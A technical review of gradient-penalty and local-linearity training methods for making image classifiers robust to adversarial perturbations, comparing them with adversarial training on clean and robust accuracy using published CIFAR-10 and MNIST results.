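# Local linearity and input-gradient regularisation for adversarial robustness, and their effect on clean accuracy

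## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the shape of the loss

Input-gradient regularisation and local linearity regularisation are two ways of training an image classifier so that small, deliberate changes to an image do not change the predicted class. Each adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, based on how the loss behaves near each training image. The main alternative is adversarial training, which trains the network on images that have already been altered in this way. This works, but it is slow and usually makes the network less accurate on ordinary images.

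A neural network classifier takes the pixels of an image x and returns a score, or logit, for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss ℓ(x) is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label y. The loss is close to zero when this probability is close to one, and grows large as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the average loss.

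An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that the network now puts in the wrong class. Researchers usually limit the alteration with a perturbation radius ε, the most that any single pixel value may change. With ε = 8/255, each value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may independently move up or down by as much as 8 units. Some papers round this radius to 0.031. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 such values per image. Below, δ is the list of changes to all the values in an image, and B(ε) is the set of all δ within the radius.

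Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated radius. The two can differ greatly. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network in the ordinary way and measured 93.81% clean accuracy, but 0.00% robust accuracy under a ten-step attack with ε = 0.031.

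### Adversarial training and what it costs

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in B(ε) of ℓ(x + δ) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed input change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so in practice it is approximated with an attack. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, uses gradient ascent to raise the loss.

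PGD starts from a random point inside the allowed region. In each step the attacker runs the current image forward through the network to get the loss, then runs a backward pass to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Only the sign of each derivative matters. The attacker moves each value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and then returns any value that has strayed beyond ε to the nearest permitted one:

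δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇ℓ(x + δ)), between −ε and ε )

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps with α = 2 and ε = 8 in pixel units. A pixel value that started at 100 and has reached 107 moves to 109 if its derivative is positive, and clipping then brings it back to 108.

An ordinary training update needs one forward and one backward pass. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass, and the steps have to run one after another because each begins where the last one ended. Training with K attack steps therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation. Seven steps take about eight times as much, and the thirty steps sometimes used on ImageNet (a much larger dataset, with 1,000 classes) take about thirty-one times as much.

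Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images, about eight points higher.

TRADES, the best-known variant, makes that price adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting the robust error into two parts: images that the network gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary between classes. Their training objective has one term for each:

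min over θ of the average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's prediction and L is a cross-entropy loss. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second compares the prediction at the image with the prediction at its worst neighbour, without using the true label. The weight 1/λ, which some later papers call β, sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a small CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. TRADES still has to search for the worst neighbour at every update, so it does not by itself reduce the amount of computation.

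### Slope and straightness

A penalty on the shape of the loss could in principle replace most of that search. The starting point is the input gradient ∇ℓ(x), the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels. (Training ordinarily uses the derivative with respect to the weights, which is a different object.) For small changes, calculus gives the first-order expansion

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x)

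where δᵀ∇ℓ(x) multiplies each pixel's change by that pixel's derivative and adds up the results. If the approximation were exact, the attacker's problem would be trivial. The best move is to shift every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its derivative's sign, which raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. This one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It also shows why tiny changes can do so much damage. Suppose the derivatives on a CIFAR-10 image average only 0.01 in size, with pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1. At ε = 8/255 the predicted rise is 0.031 × 3,072 × 0.01, or nearly 1, which is enough to cut the probability of the correct class to well under half of what it was.

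Real networks are not straight lines, so the expansion has an error. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, defined the local linearity measure γ as the largest such error anywhere within the radius:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ in B(ε) of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x) |

It follows at once that, for every permitted change,

| ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) | ≤ | δᵀ∇ℓ(x) | + γ(ε, x)

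A clean image with a low loss therefore keeps a low loss nearby if the gradient is small and the loss stays close to its linear approximation. Neither condition is enough alone. The loss can have zero gradient at the image and still rise sharply three pixel units away. If the loss is exactly linear but steep, the image is easy to attack, because a single FGSM step finds the worst point nearby.

Gradient penalties address the first condition by adding a term to the training loss that grows with the size of ∇ℓ(x). Linearity penalties address the second by reducing γ. The local linearity regularizer (LLR) of Qin and colleagues also reduces γ, and it adds a slope term.

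### Margin and Lipschitz constant

A related way to describe robustness looks at the scores rather than the loss. The local Lipschitz constant L of a network at an image is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input within radius ε. (Papers differ on how they add up the change over several scores. In the example below L applies to each score separately.) The margin is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. If no score can move faster than L, then within the radius the correct score can fall by at most Lε and a rival can rise by at most Lε, so the answer cannot change as long as

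margin > 2Lε

Yang and colleagues prove a version of this condition.

A network's Lipschitz constant L means little without its margin, the gap between its top score and the runner-up. A perturbation of size ε can reduce the margin by at most 2Lε. With ε = 0.03, a network with L = 10 and a margin of 0.5 at some image could lose up to 2 × 10 × 0.03 = 0.6, so an attacker may be able to change its answer. A network with L = 40 and a margin of 3 could lose at most 2.4, so its answer is guaranteed not to change, even though its constant is four times as large. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten also multiplies both its constant and its margin by ten, but changes none of its decisions. A low measured Lipschitz constant is therefore evidence of robustness only if the margin has not shrunk along with it.

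### When robustness is only apparent

A robust accuracy of 50% means that one particular attack failed on half the images, though perturbations that would succeed on them may still exist. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that an attack that stops short of the worst point gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Weak attacks can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

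The worst errors come from gradient masking, in which a network's gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference and concluded that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. They also listed warning signs: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without access to the gradients beats one with access, random search succeeds where gradients fail, or a larger radius doesn't make an attack more successful. These signs are useful, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence that shows none of them may still mask its gradients, particularly if it injects random noise.

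Masking can arise unintentionally. Qin and colleagues ran adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with only one or two PGD steps, which reduces computation. The networks reached 84.42% and 83.67% clean accuracy, respectively, but both fell to 0.0% under a strong attack. With four steps, accuracy under the same attack was 45.91%. Training with one or two steps had made the loss surface so jagged that an attack with few steps failed to find adversarial examples that the strong attack could find.

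Large scores alone can also cause masking. When the probability of the correct class is almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is almost exactly 0, and computer arithmetic may round it to 0. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, but stronger tests lowered this to 40.22%. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes no decision, made ordinary PGD far more effective. Gradient penalties are especially open to this problem because they are designed to make the input gradient small, and large scores can do that without making the network more robust.

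Two stronger tests recur in the literature on these penalties. The first is the multi-targeted attack of Gowal and colleagues. A common form of PGD tries to raise whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, and it can spend all its steps on a class that never overtakes the correct one. Gowal and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with two wrong classes. One overtakes the correct class if the image moves left, while the other gets closer to the correct class's score if the image moves right but never exceeds it. A random start leads the wrong way half the time, so two attempts have a 75% chance of success. The multi-targeted attack always succeeds in this example because it targets each wrong class in turn and counts success on any of them. It needs nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, where researchers often omit it or target only the most likely classes.

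The second is AutoAttack, in which Croce and Hein combine four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody can tune them badly:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adapts automatically;
- the same procedure aimed at one wrong class at a time, using a loss that stays the same when the scores are rescaled;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the answer;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

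An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four of AutoAttack's attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than ten points. The exception was the LLR model of Qin and colleagues, which scored 52.84% against a reported 52.81%, and its original evaluation had used much more computation. By 2022, AutoAttack was the standard evaluation for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. AutoAttack is still only a set of attacks, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test.

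The penalties would have an advantage over adversarial training if they gave the same robustness with a smaller loss of clean accuracy, measured under an attack strong enough to make the robustness figures credible. The comparison has to be at equal robustness because a method can keep more clean accuracy by being less robust. For example, TRADES at its lowest setting kept 91.31% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of about 27%. A penalty with similar results would show no advantage in accuracy, though training with it might take less compute.

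## Penalising the input gradient, 1991 to 2018

The first gradient penalty came more than twenty years before researchers described adversarial examples in neural networks, and its purpose was to raise clean accuracy. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, wanted a network that made fewer mistakes on characters it had not seen in training. They reasoned that a small change to the input should cause only a small change in the output, and they added a term to the loss to encourage this. They called the method double backpropagation. In the notation of the previous section, it minimises the average of

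ℓ(x) + λ · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂²

where ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂² is the sum of the squared derivatives over all the pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and Le Cun used a squared-error loss. Later work on image classifiers mostly uses cross-entropy.

The name refers to two rounds of differentiation. The first backward pass computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value, as in an attack. Those derivatives depend on the weights, so the penalty does too. A second backward pass, which runs back through both the first pass and the network, computes the derivative of the penalty with respect to each weight, and training then updates the weights as usual.

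A network with one pixel x, one weight w and output wx is enough to show both rounds. If the loss is (wx − y)², the first round gives the input gradient 2w(wx − y), so the squared penalty is 4w²(wx − y)². The second round differentiates this with respect to w:

8w(wx − y)² + 8w²x(wx − y)

With w = 2 and x = y = 1, the input gradient is 4, the penalty is 16 and its derivative with respect to the weight is 48. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking w, which makes the output less sensitive to the pixel, or by bringing wx closer to y. When wx equals y, the penalty is zero however large w is.

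The same thing happens in full-sized networks. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, writes the input gradient as the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the pixels, multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. With cross-entropy, the second factor is nearly zero when the network is very confident, as in the masking example of the previous section, so the penalty can be small even if the outputs change steeply with the pixels.

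The second round of backpropagation was once difficult in practice. Etmann notes that Drucker and Le Cun worked out the formulas only for networks with one hidden layer. According to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), early attempts to use the penalty against adversarial examples relied on approximations, such as a separate penalty for each layer, because the derivative was difficult to compute. Modern software computes this derivative automatically.

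### Why the penalty resembles adversarial training

If the loss were exactly linear near the image, the worst change within the radius would be the FGSM step described earlier. Write gᵢ for the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel value i. Each value can add at most ε|gᵢ| to the loss, and the FGSM step reaches that limit for all of them at once, so

max over δ in B(ε) of δᵀ∇ℓ(x) = ε · Σ|gᵢ| = ε · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

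The sum of absolute values is the ℓ1 norm. It is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value in a list and the quantity that ε limits here. If ε instead limits the Euclidean length of δ, the ℓ2 norm, the attacker's best move is along the gradient and the maximum is ε · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂. The inner maximum of adversarial training then becomes the clean loss plus a gradient penalty, and the norm of the attack determines the norm of the penalty.

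For the CIFAR-10 image in the earlier example (3,072 values, average absolute derivative 0.01), the gradient's ℓ1 norm is about 30.7, so the predicted rise in the loss at ε = 8/255 is about 0.96. If each value instead moves by ε in a random direction, and every derivative has size 0.01, most of the contributions cancel and the loss typically changes by only about 0.017. The attack's effect is about 55 times as large because it moves every value in the direction that increases the loss.

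Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived the penalty for the whole family of norms and showed that FGSM is the ℓ∞ case. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, made the link to training explicit. Suppose that training averages the loss on a clean image and the loss on its FGSM version. To first order, the average is

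½ [ ℓ(x) + ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ ] = ℓ(x) + (ε/2) · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

which is an ℓ1 gradient penalty of weight ε/2. Double backpropagation corresponds in the same way to training on ℓ2 attacks, apart from the square on the norm. The equivalence holds only while the linear approximation does. Multi-step PGD exists because, at useful radii, that approximation often fails.

Lyu and colleagues used the equivalence in the other direction, training on images shifted along the gradient. This avoids the second round of differentiation and takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training. It also improved clean accuracy. On MNIST, their ℓ2 version lowered one network's test error from 0.94% to 0.78%, while an earlier FGSM version had reached 0.84%. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network's error fell from 12.93% to 12.28%. These gains support Drucker and Le Cun's original aim, but they provide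 little evidence about resistance to attacks, because Lyu and colleagues measured robustness with random Gaussian noise.

### Ross and Doshi-Velez

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, ran the first extended test of double backpropagation as a defence. They trained small convolutional networks on three sets of simple images: MNIST digits, house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), and letters in varied typefaces (notMNIST). They compared the squared ℓ2 penalty with ordinary training, adversarial training on FGSM examples at ε = 0.3, and defensive distillation, in which a network learns from the softened outputs of an earlier copy of itself. They chose the λ with the best accuracy against transferred FGSM examples among those that kept at least 97% of normal validation accuracy. This selection rule partly explains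 their observation that the penalty rarely changed clean accuracy much.

In a transferred attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples for one network and tries them on another. The gradient-penalised networks resisted these attacks better than all the others at large radii, although FGSM training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the radius used in that training. The penalised networks looked vulnerable to white-box attacks, which use the target network's own gradients, and the examples from these attacks also fooled all the other networks. On SVHN, combining the penalty with FGSM training gave the best results against white-box and ordinary transferred attacks.

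Ross and Doshi-Velez also asked whether a person might make the mistakes that successful attacks caused. They used two attacks that aim at a chosen wrong class. JSMA changes a few pixels at a time until the network predicts that class, and the other attack repeats a targeted version of FGSM. Eleven people each looked at 30 of the resulting images, without knowing the original labels, and gave the two answers they thought most plausible. The networks in this test had a slightly different gradient penalty and less training than those in the main experiments.

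| Training | MNIST: person chose the target | MNIST: mistake reasonable | SVHN: person chose the target | SVHN: mistake reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Distillation | 0.0% | 23.5% | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the person found the target plausible or could not recognise the image as any digit. Attacks on the penalised networks seem to have redrawn the digit more often, while attacks on the other networks added specks. The sample was small, and the differences in unreasonable mistakes between penalised and ordinary networks had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The test also left out adversarially trained networks.

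Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that the penalty increased robustness at least as much as adversarial training. Their evidence supports this for transferred single-step attacks on simple images, when the comparison is with single-step (FGSM) adversarial training. In their experiments, the penalty also slowed training less. It slightly more than doubled the time per batch, while FGSM training took closer to three times as long as ordinary training.

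### Scores, margins and image size

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the slopes of the scores instead of the slope of the loss. Their penalty uses the Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian J, which contains the derivative of every score with respect to every pixel value. These derivatives do not vanish as the probability of the correct class approaches one, so the penalty avoids the problem with confident networks.

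It also brings in the margin. If the scores were linear near the image, the Euclidean distance to the boundary with a rival class would be the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. That length is at most √2 · ‖J‖_F, so to first order an attacker needs a change of size at least

margin / (√2 · ‖J‖_F)

On MNIST, the penalty lowered the average Frobenius norm on clean images from 0.14 to 0.0315, while adversarial training left it at 0.141. If the margin stays the same, the drop more than quadruples the bound. Jakubovitz and Giryes rely on the cross-entropy term to keep the margin large.

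Jakubovitz and Giryes reported better results than adversarial training and input-gradient regularisation against FGSM and against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest class boundary, with little change in clean accuracy. They did not test against PGD. The added computation is another difficulty. They count one extra backpropagation step per update, and limit the extra work by adding the penalty only in a second phase after normal training. Etmann, however, points out that the Frobenius norm takes one gradient penalty per class, or ten on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet. His algorithm reduces the computation by up to a third for some activation functions.

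Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that input gradients are large partly because images have many pixels. Standard initialisation gives a neuron with d pixel values as inputs weights of typical size 1/√d, so that its output has the same spread whatever the number of inputs. The largest change an ℓ∞ attack can make to that output is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which grows like d/√d = √d. They proved that the same growth holds at the start of training for a wide class of deep ReLU networks, almost regardless of architecture. A 224 × 224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the untrained network would be about seven times as sensitive to an attack with the same ε.

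In their experiments, this dependence persisted after both ordinary and PGD training, but faded as the regularisation became stronger. Continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could still raise clean test accuracy, but the last few percentage points came with much larger gradients and much less robustness. Gradient norms also differed greatly between training and test images, so a network can keep the penalty low on its training images and still have large gradients on others.

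### Average slope and largest slope

A penalty averaged over the training images can leave a few very steep places. If 999 images have a gradient norm of 0.5 and one has a norm of 50, the average is only 0.55. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, separated the two quantities. The average gradient norm is a total-variation penalty, a standard tool in image processing for limiting how much a function varies overall. The Lipschitz constant of the loss is the largest gradient norm anywhere in the input space, so only a penalty on the maximum controls it directly. Their training objective has a term for each:

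average loss + ε · (average of ‖∇ℓ‖) + λ · (maximum of ‖∇ℓ‖)

Here ε is the weight of the first penalty. In practice, Finlay and colleagues took both the average and the maximum over the current batch of images and estimated the norms by finite differences. They warn that the largest gradient found on a set of images can be far below the true Lipschitz constant, because the gradient may be largest somewhere between those images.

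The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 test images with ℓ2 gradient norms. The median distance is the Euclidean size of the change that fools the network on half the images. Robust accuracy is measured against iterative FGSM, a close relative of PGD, at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Median distance | Average gradient norm | Largest gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
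| Ordinary | 95.9% | 0% | 0.09 | 1.90 | 85.21 |
| ε = 0.01 | 96.4% | 1.7% | 0.30 | 0.59 | 32.13 |
| ε = 0.01, λ = 0.1 | 95.9% | 1.9% | 0.31 | 0.55 | 4.10 |
| ε = 0.1, λ = 0.1 | 94.6% | 8.4% | 0.48 | 1.19 | 31.96 |

Adding the Lipschitz term at ε = 0.01 cut the largest measured gradient by a factor of almost eight, but the median distance hardly changed. The most robust network in the table has an average gradient twice that of the two networks above it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had reported a one-to-one relationship between average gradient norm and vulnerability. These results suggest that the relationship does not hold for every choice of penalty, and that measuring gradients is a poor substitute for testing a network's robustness with an attack.

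The table also contains an early version of the clean-accuracy claim. The weakest penalty more than tripled the median distance and slightly raised clean accuracy. Against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, however, even the strongest of these networks kept only 8.4% robust accuracy, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8%. The penalised network was about seven points more accurate on clean images, but the two were far from equally robust to these attacks. The order reversed for ℓ2 changes of length 100/255, so each network did better against the kind of attack that matched its training. The penalised network's error rate was 37.2%, compared with the roughly 90% that Finlay and colleagues cite for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

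### The doubts of 2018

In *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019) called the experimental evidence for gradient penalties mixed and judged that the penalties had not yet been competitive with multi-step adversarial training. They also described general scepticism towards defences based on small gradients that followed the 2018 critique of gradient masking by Athalye and colleagues.

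Part of that critique does not apply to gradient penalties. Some defences process the image with steps that have no usable derivative, or add randomness, and an attacker can get round these defences by substituting a differentiable approximation. A network trained with a gradient penalty is deterministic after training, and backpropagation gives its true input gradient.

Vanishing gradients are a more serious concern. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's distilled networks on MNIST and notMNIST, the gradients became so small that FGSM often left the image unchanged, and the apparent robustness disappeared under perturbations made for another network. Their gradient-penalised networks kept small but non-zero probabilities for the wrong classes, and their gradients stayed at moderate sizes. This is reassuring, but every new gradient-penalised network needs the same check.

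The most directly applicable objection is that limiting sensitivity to infinitesimal changes constrains the network only very near the training examples, an earlier warning that *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) repeats. An attacker allowed perturbations of 8/255 can move further away. Finlay and Oberman note that in a ReLU network, the loss can have a small gradient at an image but rise quickly a very short distance from it. FGSM is a weak test for this problem because it relies on the same linear approximation as the penalty. An iterative attack can also fail if it starts where the gradient is misleading.

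The published failures of gradient penalties, however, do not look like masking. Ross and Doshi-Velez's networks resisted transferred examples but failed against white-box ones, the reverse of the usual signs of masking. Iterative FGSM, an ordinary gradient attack, was also enough to reduce the accuracy of the strongest CIFAR-10 network in the table above to 8.4%.

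## A cheaper gradient penalty and its robustness bounds, 2019

Finlay and Oberman derived lower bounds on the smallest perturbation that can change a network's prediction, aiming to give gradient penalties a firmer theoretical basis. They also replaced double backpropagation with an approximation that needs less computation, to make the penalties practical for large networks. In their experiments, networks trained with the approximation were more robust than those trained with the exact penalty.

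### Two lower bounds

The bounds need a loss whose value shows whether the answer is right. Cross-entropy does not quite do this: a network can be right when it gives the correct class a probability of 0.3, if every other class has less, and wrong when it gives the correct class 0.4. Finlay and Oberman therefore used

ℓ(x) = (highest output for a wrong class) − (output for the correct class)

This loss is negative when the network classifies the input correctly and reaches ℓ₀ = 0 at the boundary between classes, so the loss gap, ℓ₀ − ℓ(x), is the margin.

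For the first bound, let L be the Lipschitz constant of this loss, its largest gradient norm over all inputs. A perturbation v can raise the loss by at most L‖v‖, and an attack succeeds only if the rise closes the gap, so a successful attack needs

‖v‖ ≥ (ℓ₀ − ℓ(x)) / L

This is the earlier condition, margin > 2Lε, in another form. The factor of 2 disappears because L now describes the margin rather than each score separately. The bound is usually weak, because one steep place anywhere lowers it for every image. In an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Finlay and Oberman measured an average ℓ2 gradient norm of 3.05 and a maximum of 122.34, about 40 times the average.

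The second bound uses the gradient at the image in question and makes an allowance for the error of the linear approximation:

ω(ε) = max over all x and all ‖v‖ ≤ ε of [ ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x) − vᵀ∇ℓ(x) ]

This is close to the local linearity measure γ, but it takes the worst case over all images and counts only errors in which the loss rises above the straight line. Within radius ε, the loss can rise by at most ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖\* + ω(ε), where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm (ℓ1 when ε limits each pixel value). The smallest successful perturbation is therefore at least ε if

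(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖\* ≥ ε

Suppose an image has a loss gap of 2 in raw scores, ω is 0.5 at a radius of 8/255, and the gradient's ℓ1 norm is 30. The left side is (2 − 0.5)/30 = 0.05, which is more than 8/255 (about 0.031), so no perturbation smaller than 8/255 can succeed. If ω rises to 1.9 and the gradient stays the same, the left side falls to 0.1/30, or about 0.003. The image may still be safe, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

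Nobody can compute L or ω exactly for a network of useful size. Finlay and Oberman estimated them by recording the largest gradient norm, or the largest linearisation error, in each of many batches, fitting an extreme-value distribution to these maxima, and taking a value far out in its tail. Bounds based on these estimates are not certificates, and some failed. For the most robust of the ℓ∞ networks trained with the new penalty, the second bound implied an error rate of at most 55.30% at 8/255, but attacks reached 58.69%. The largest gap was for a network trained with the exact penalty, where the bound implied at most 25.69% at 2/255 and the measured error rate was 41.63%. The first bound was useless against ℓ∞ attacks because it allowed an error rate of 100% at every radius.

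The loss gap is the margin, so the earlier warning applies here too, and smaller gradients do not improve either bound if the gap shrinks with them. Finlay and Oberman use this to explain why defensive distillation fails. The method changes the temperature of the softmax, a number that divides the scores before they become probabilities. A very high temperature makes the gradients small but also pushes all the probabilities towards the same value, so the gap shrinks. A very low temperature pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1, which preserves the gap but sends the Lipschitz constant towards infinity.

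Defensive distillation had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that it did not make networks significantly more robust. According to *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), a slight change to a standard attack was enough to find adversarial examples for distilled MNIST networks.

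### From the attacker's cost to the penalty

The bounds favour small gradients but do not determine which penalty to use. Finlay and Oberman derived the squared norm by changing the attacker's problem. Adversarial training sets a hard limit: every perturbation within the radius is free and every larger one is forbidden. A network can then be safe at the chosen radius and fail just beyond it. With a quadratic cost, the attacker may use a perturbation of any size but pays more for larger ones:

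max over v of [ ℓ(x + v) − ‖v‖² / (2δ) ]

A larger δ makes big perturbations cheaper. Suppose the loss is smooth, with curvature of at most C, so that the linearisation error at distance t is at most ½Ct². Write g for ‖∇ℓ(x)‖\* and t for ‖v‖. The attacker can then achieve at most

ℓ(x) + g·t + ½C·t² − t² / (2δ)

If δC is less than 1, this is a downward-opening parabola in t with its peak at t = δg/(1 − δC). The value at the peak is

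ℓ(x) + (λ/2) · g², where λ = δ / (1 − δC)

which is the clean loss plus a squared gradient penalty. Doubling the gradient norm doubles the attacker's best perturbation and quadruples the penalty. Curvature makes the required penalty stronger: with δ = 0.1 and C = 5, λ is 0.2, twice its value for a loss without curvature. In practice nobody computes C, and λ is a setting to choose by experiment.

With a hard radius δ and negligible curvature, the result is instead the unsquared penalty of the previous section, δ · g. (Finlay and Oberman print the factor as 1/δ, which must be a slip, since a larger radius has to make the penalty larger.)

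The quadratic derivation assumes that the network and the loss have two continuous derivatives. The CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ experiments used ReLU activations, whose slope jumps at zero, so the derivation only motivates the penalty for these networks and doesn't prove anything about them.

### Finite differences instead of double backpropagation

For each training image, the procedure is as follows:

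1. Run the network forward and backward to get the loss ℓ(x) and the input gradient.
2. Turn the gradient into a direction d of length 1. For the squared ℓ2 penalty, divide the gradient by its ℓ2 norm. For the squared ℓ1 penalty, take the sign of each derivative and divide by √N, where N is the number of pixel values.
3. Treat d as a constant from here on, so that no later derivative runs back through it.
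4. Move the image a distance h along d and compute the loss there.
5. Take the squared quotient [ (ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h ]² as the penalty, add λ times this to the loss, and update the weights by ordinary backpropagation.

Because d is a constant, computing the penalty and its gradient takes only two ordinary rounds of backpropagation, and neither has to differentiate through the other. Finlay and Oberman found this about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST networks and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

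The quotient is the average slope of the loss between the image and a point a distance h away, so it can differ from the slope at the image if the slope changes in between. If the slope at the image is 1 but the loss rises by 0.5 over a distance of 0.1, the quotient is 5 and the penalty is 25, whereas an exact penalty would be 1. Finlay and Oberman regard this error as useful, because the second bound requires a small ω as well as a small gradient, and an exact gradient penalty does not directly reduce ω. The quotient controls ω only loosely, though, because it uses one extra point in one direction.

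### Results on CIFAR-10

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the table gives results from the 2019 preprint and from the journal version, which Finlay and Oberman published in December 2020. Robust accuracy is the share of 1,000 test images that the model still classified correctly under four attacks, PGD and three others described below. "Free" adversarial training, from Shafahi and co-authors, uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and repeats each batch m times.

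| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.06 |
| Adversarial, 7 steps, ε = 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.82 |
| Adversarial, 7 steps, ε = 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.10 |
| Free adversarial, m = 2 | 93.18% | 77.39% | 36.05% | 1.91 |
| Free adversarial, m = 8 | 80.06% | 65.91% | 38.52% | 2.04 |
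| Exact ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.50% | 58.37% | 2.69% | 9.85 |
| Exact ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 87.38% | 66.05% | 19.63% | 9.89 |
| Finite-difference ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% | 5.22 |
| Finite-difference ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.15 |

In this table, the stronger finite-difference penalty had higher clean accuracy than adversarial training at 8/255, but not than adversarial training at 2/255. Compared with training at 8/255, the penalty was 7.3 points more accurate on clean images and more robust at 2/255, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 12.7 points lower. Adversarial training at 2/255 beat the penalty on all three measures, by 2.9 points on clean images, 1.7 points at 2/255 and 4.8 points at 8/255.

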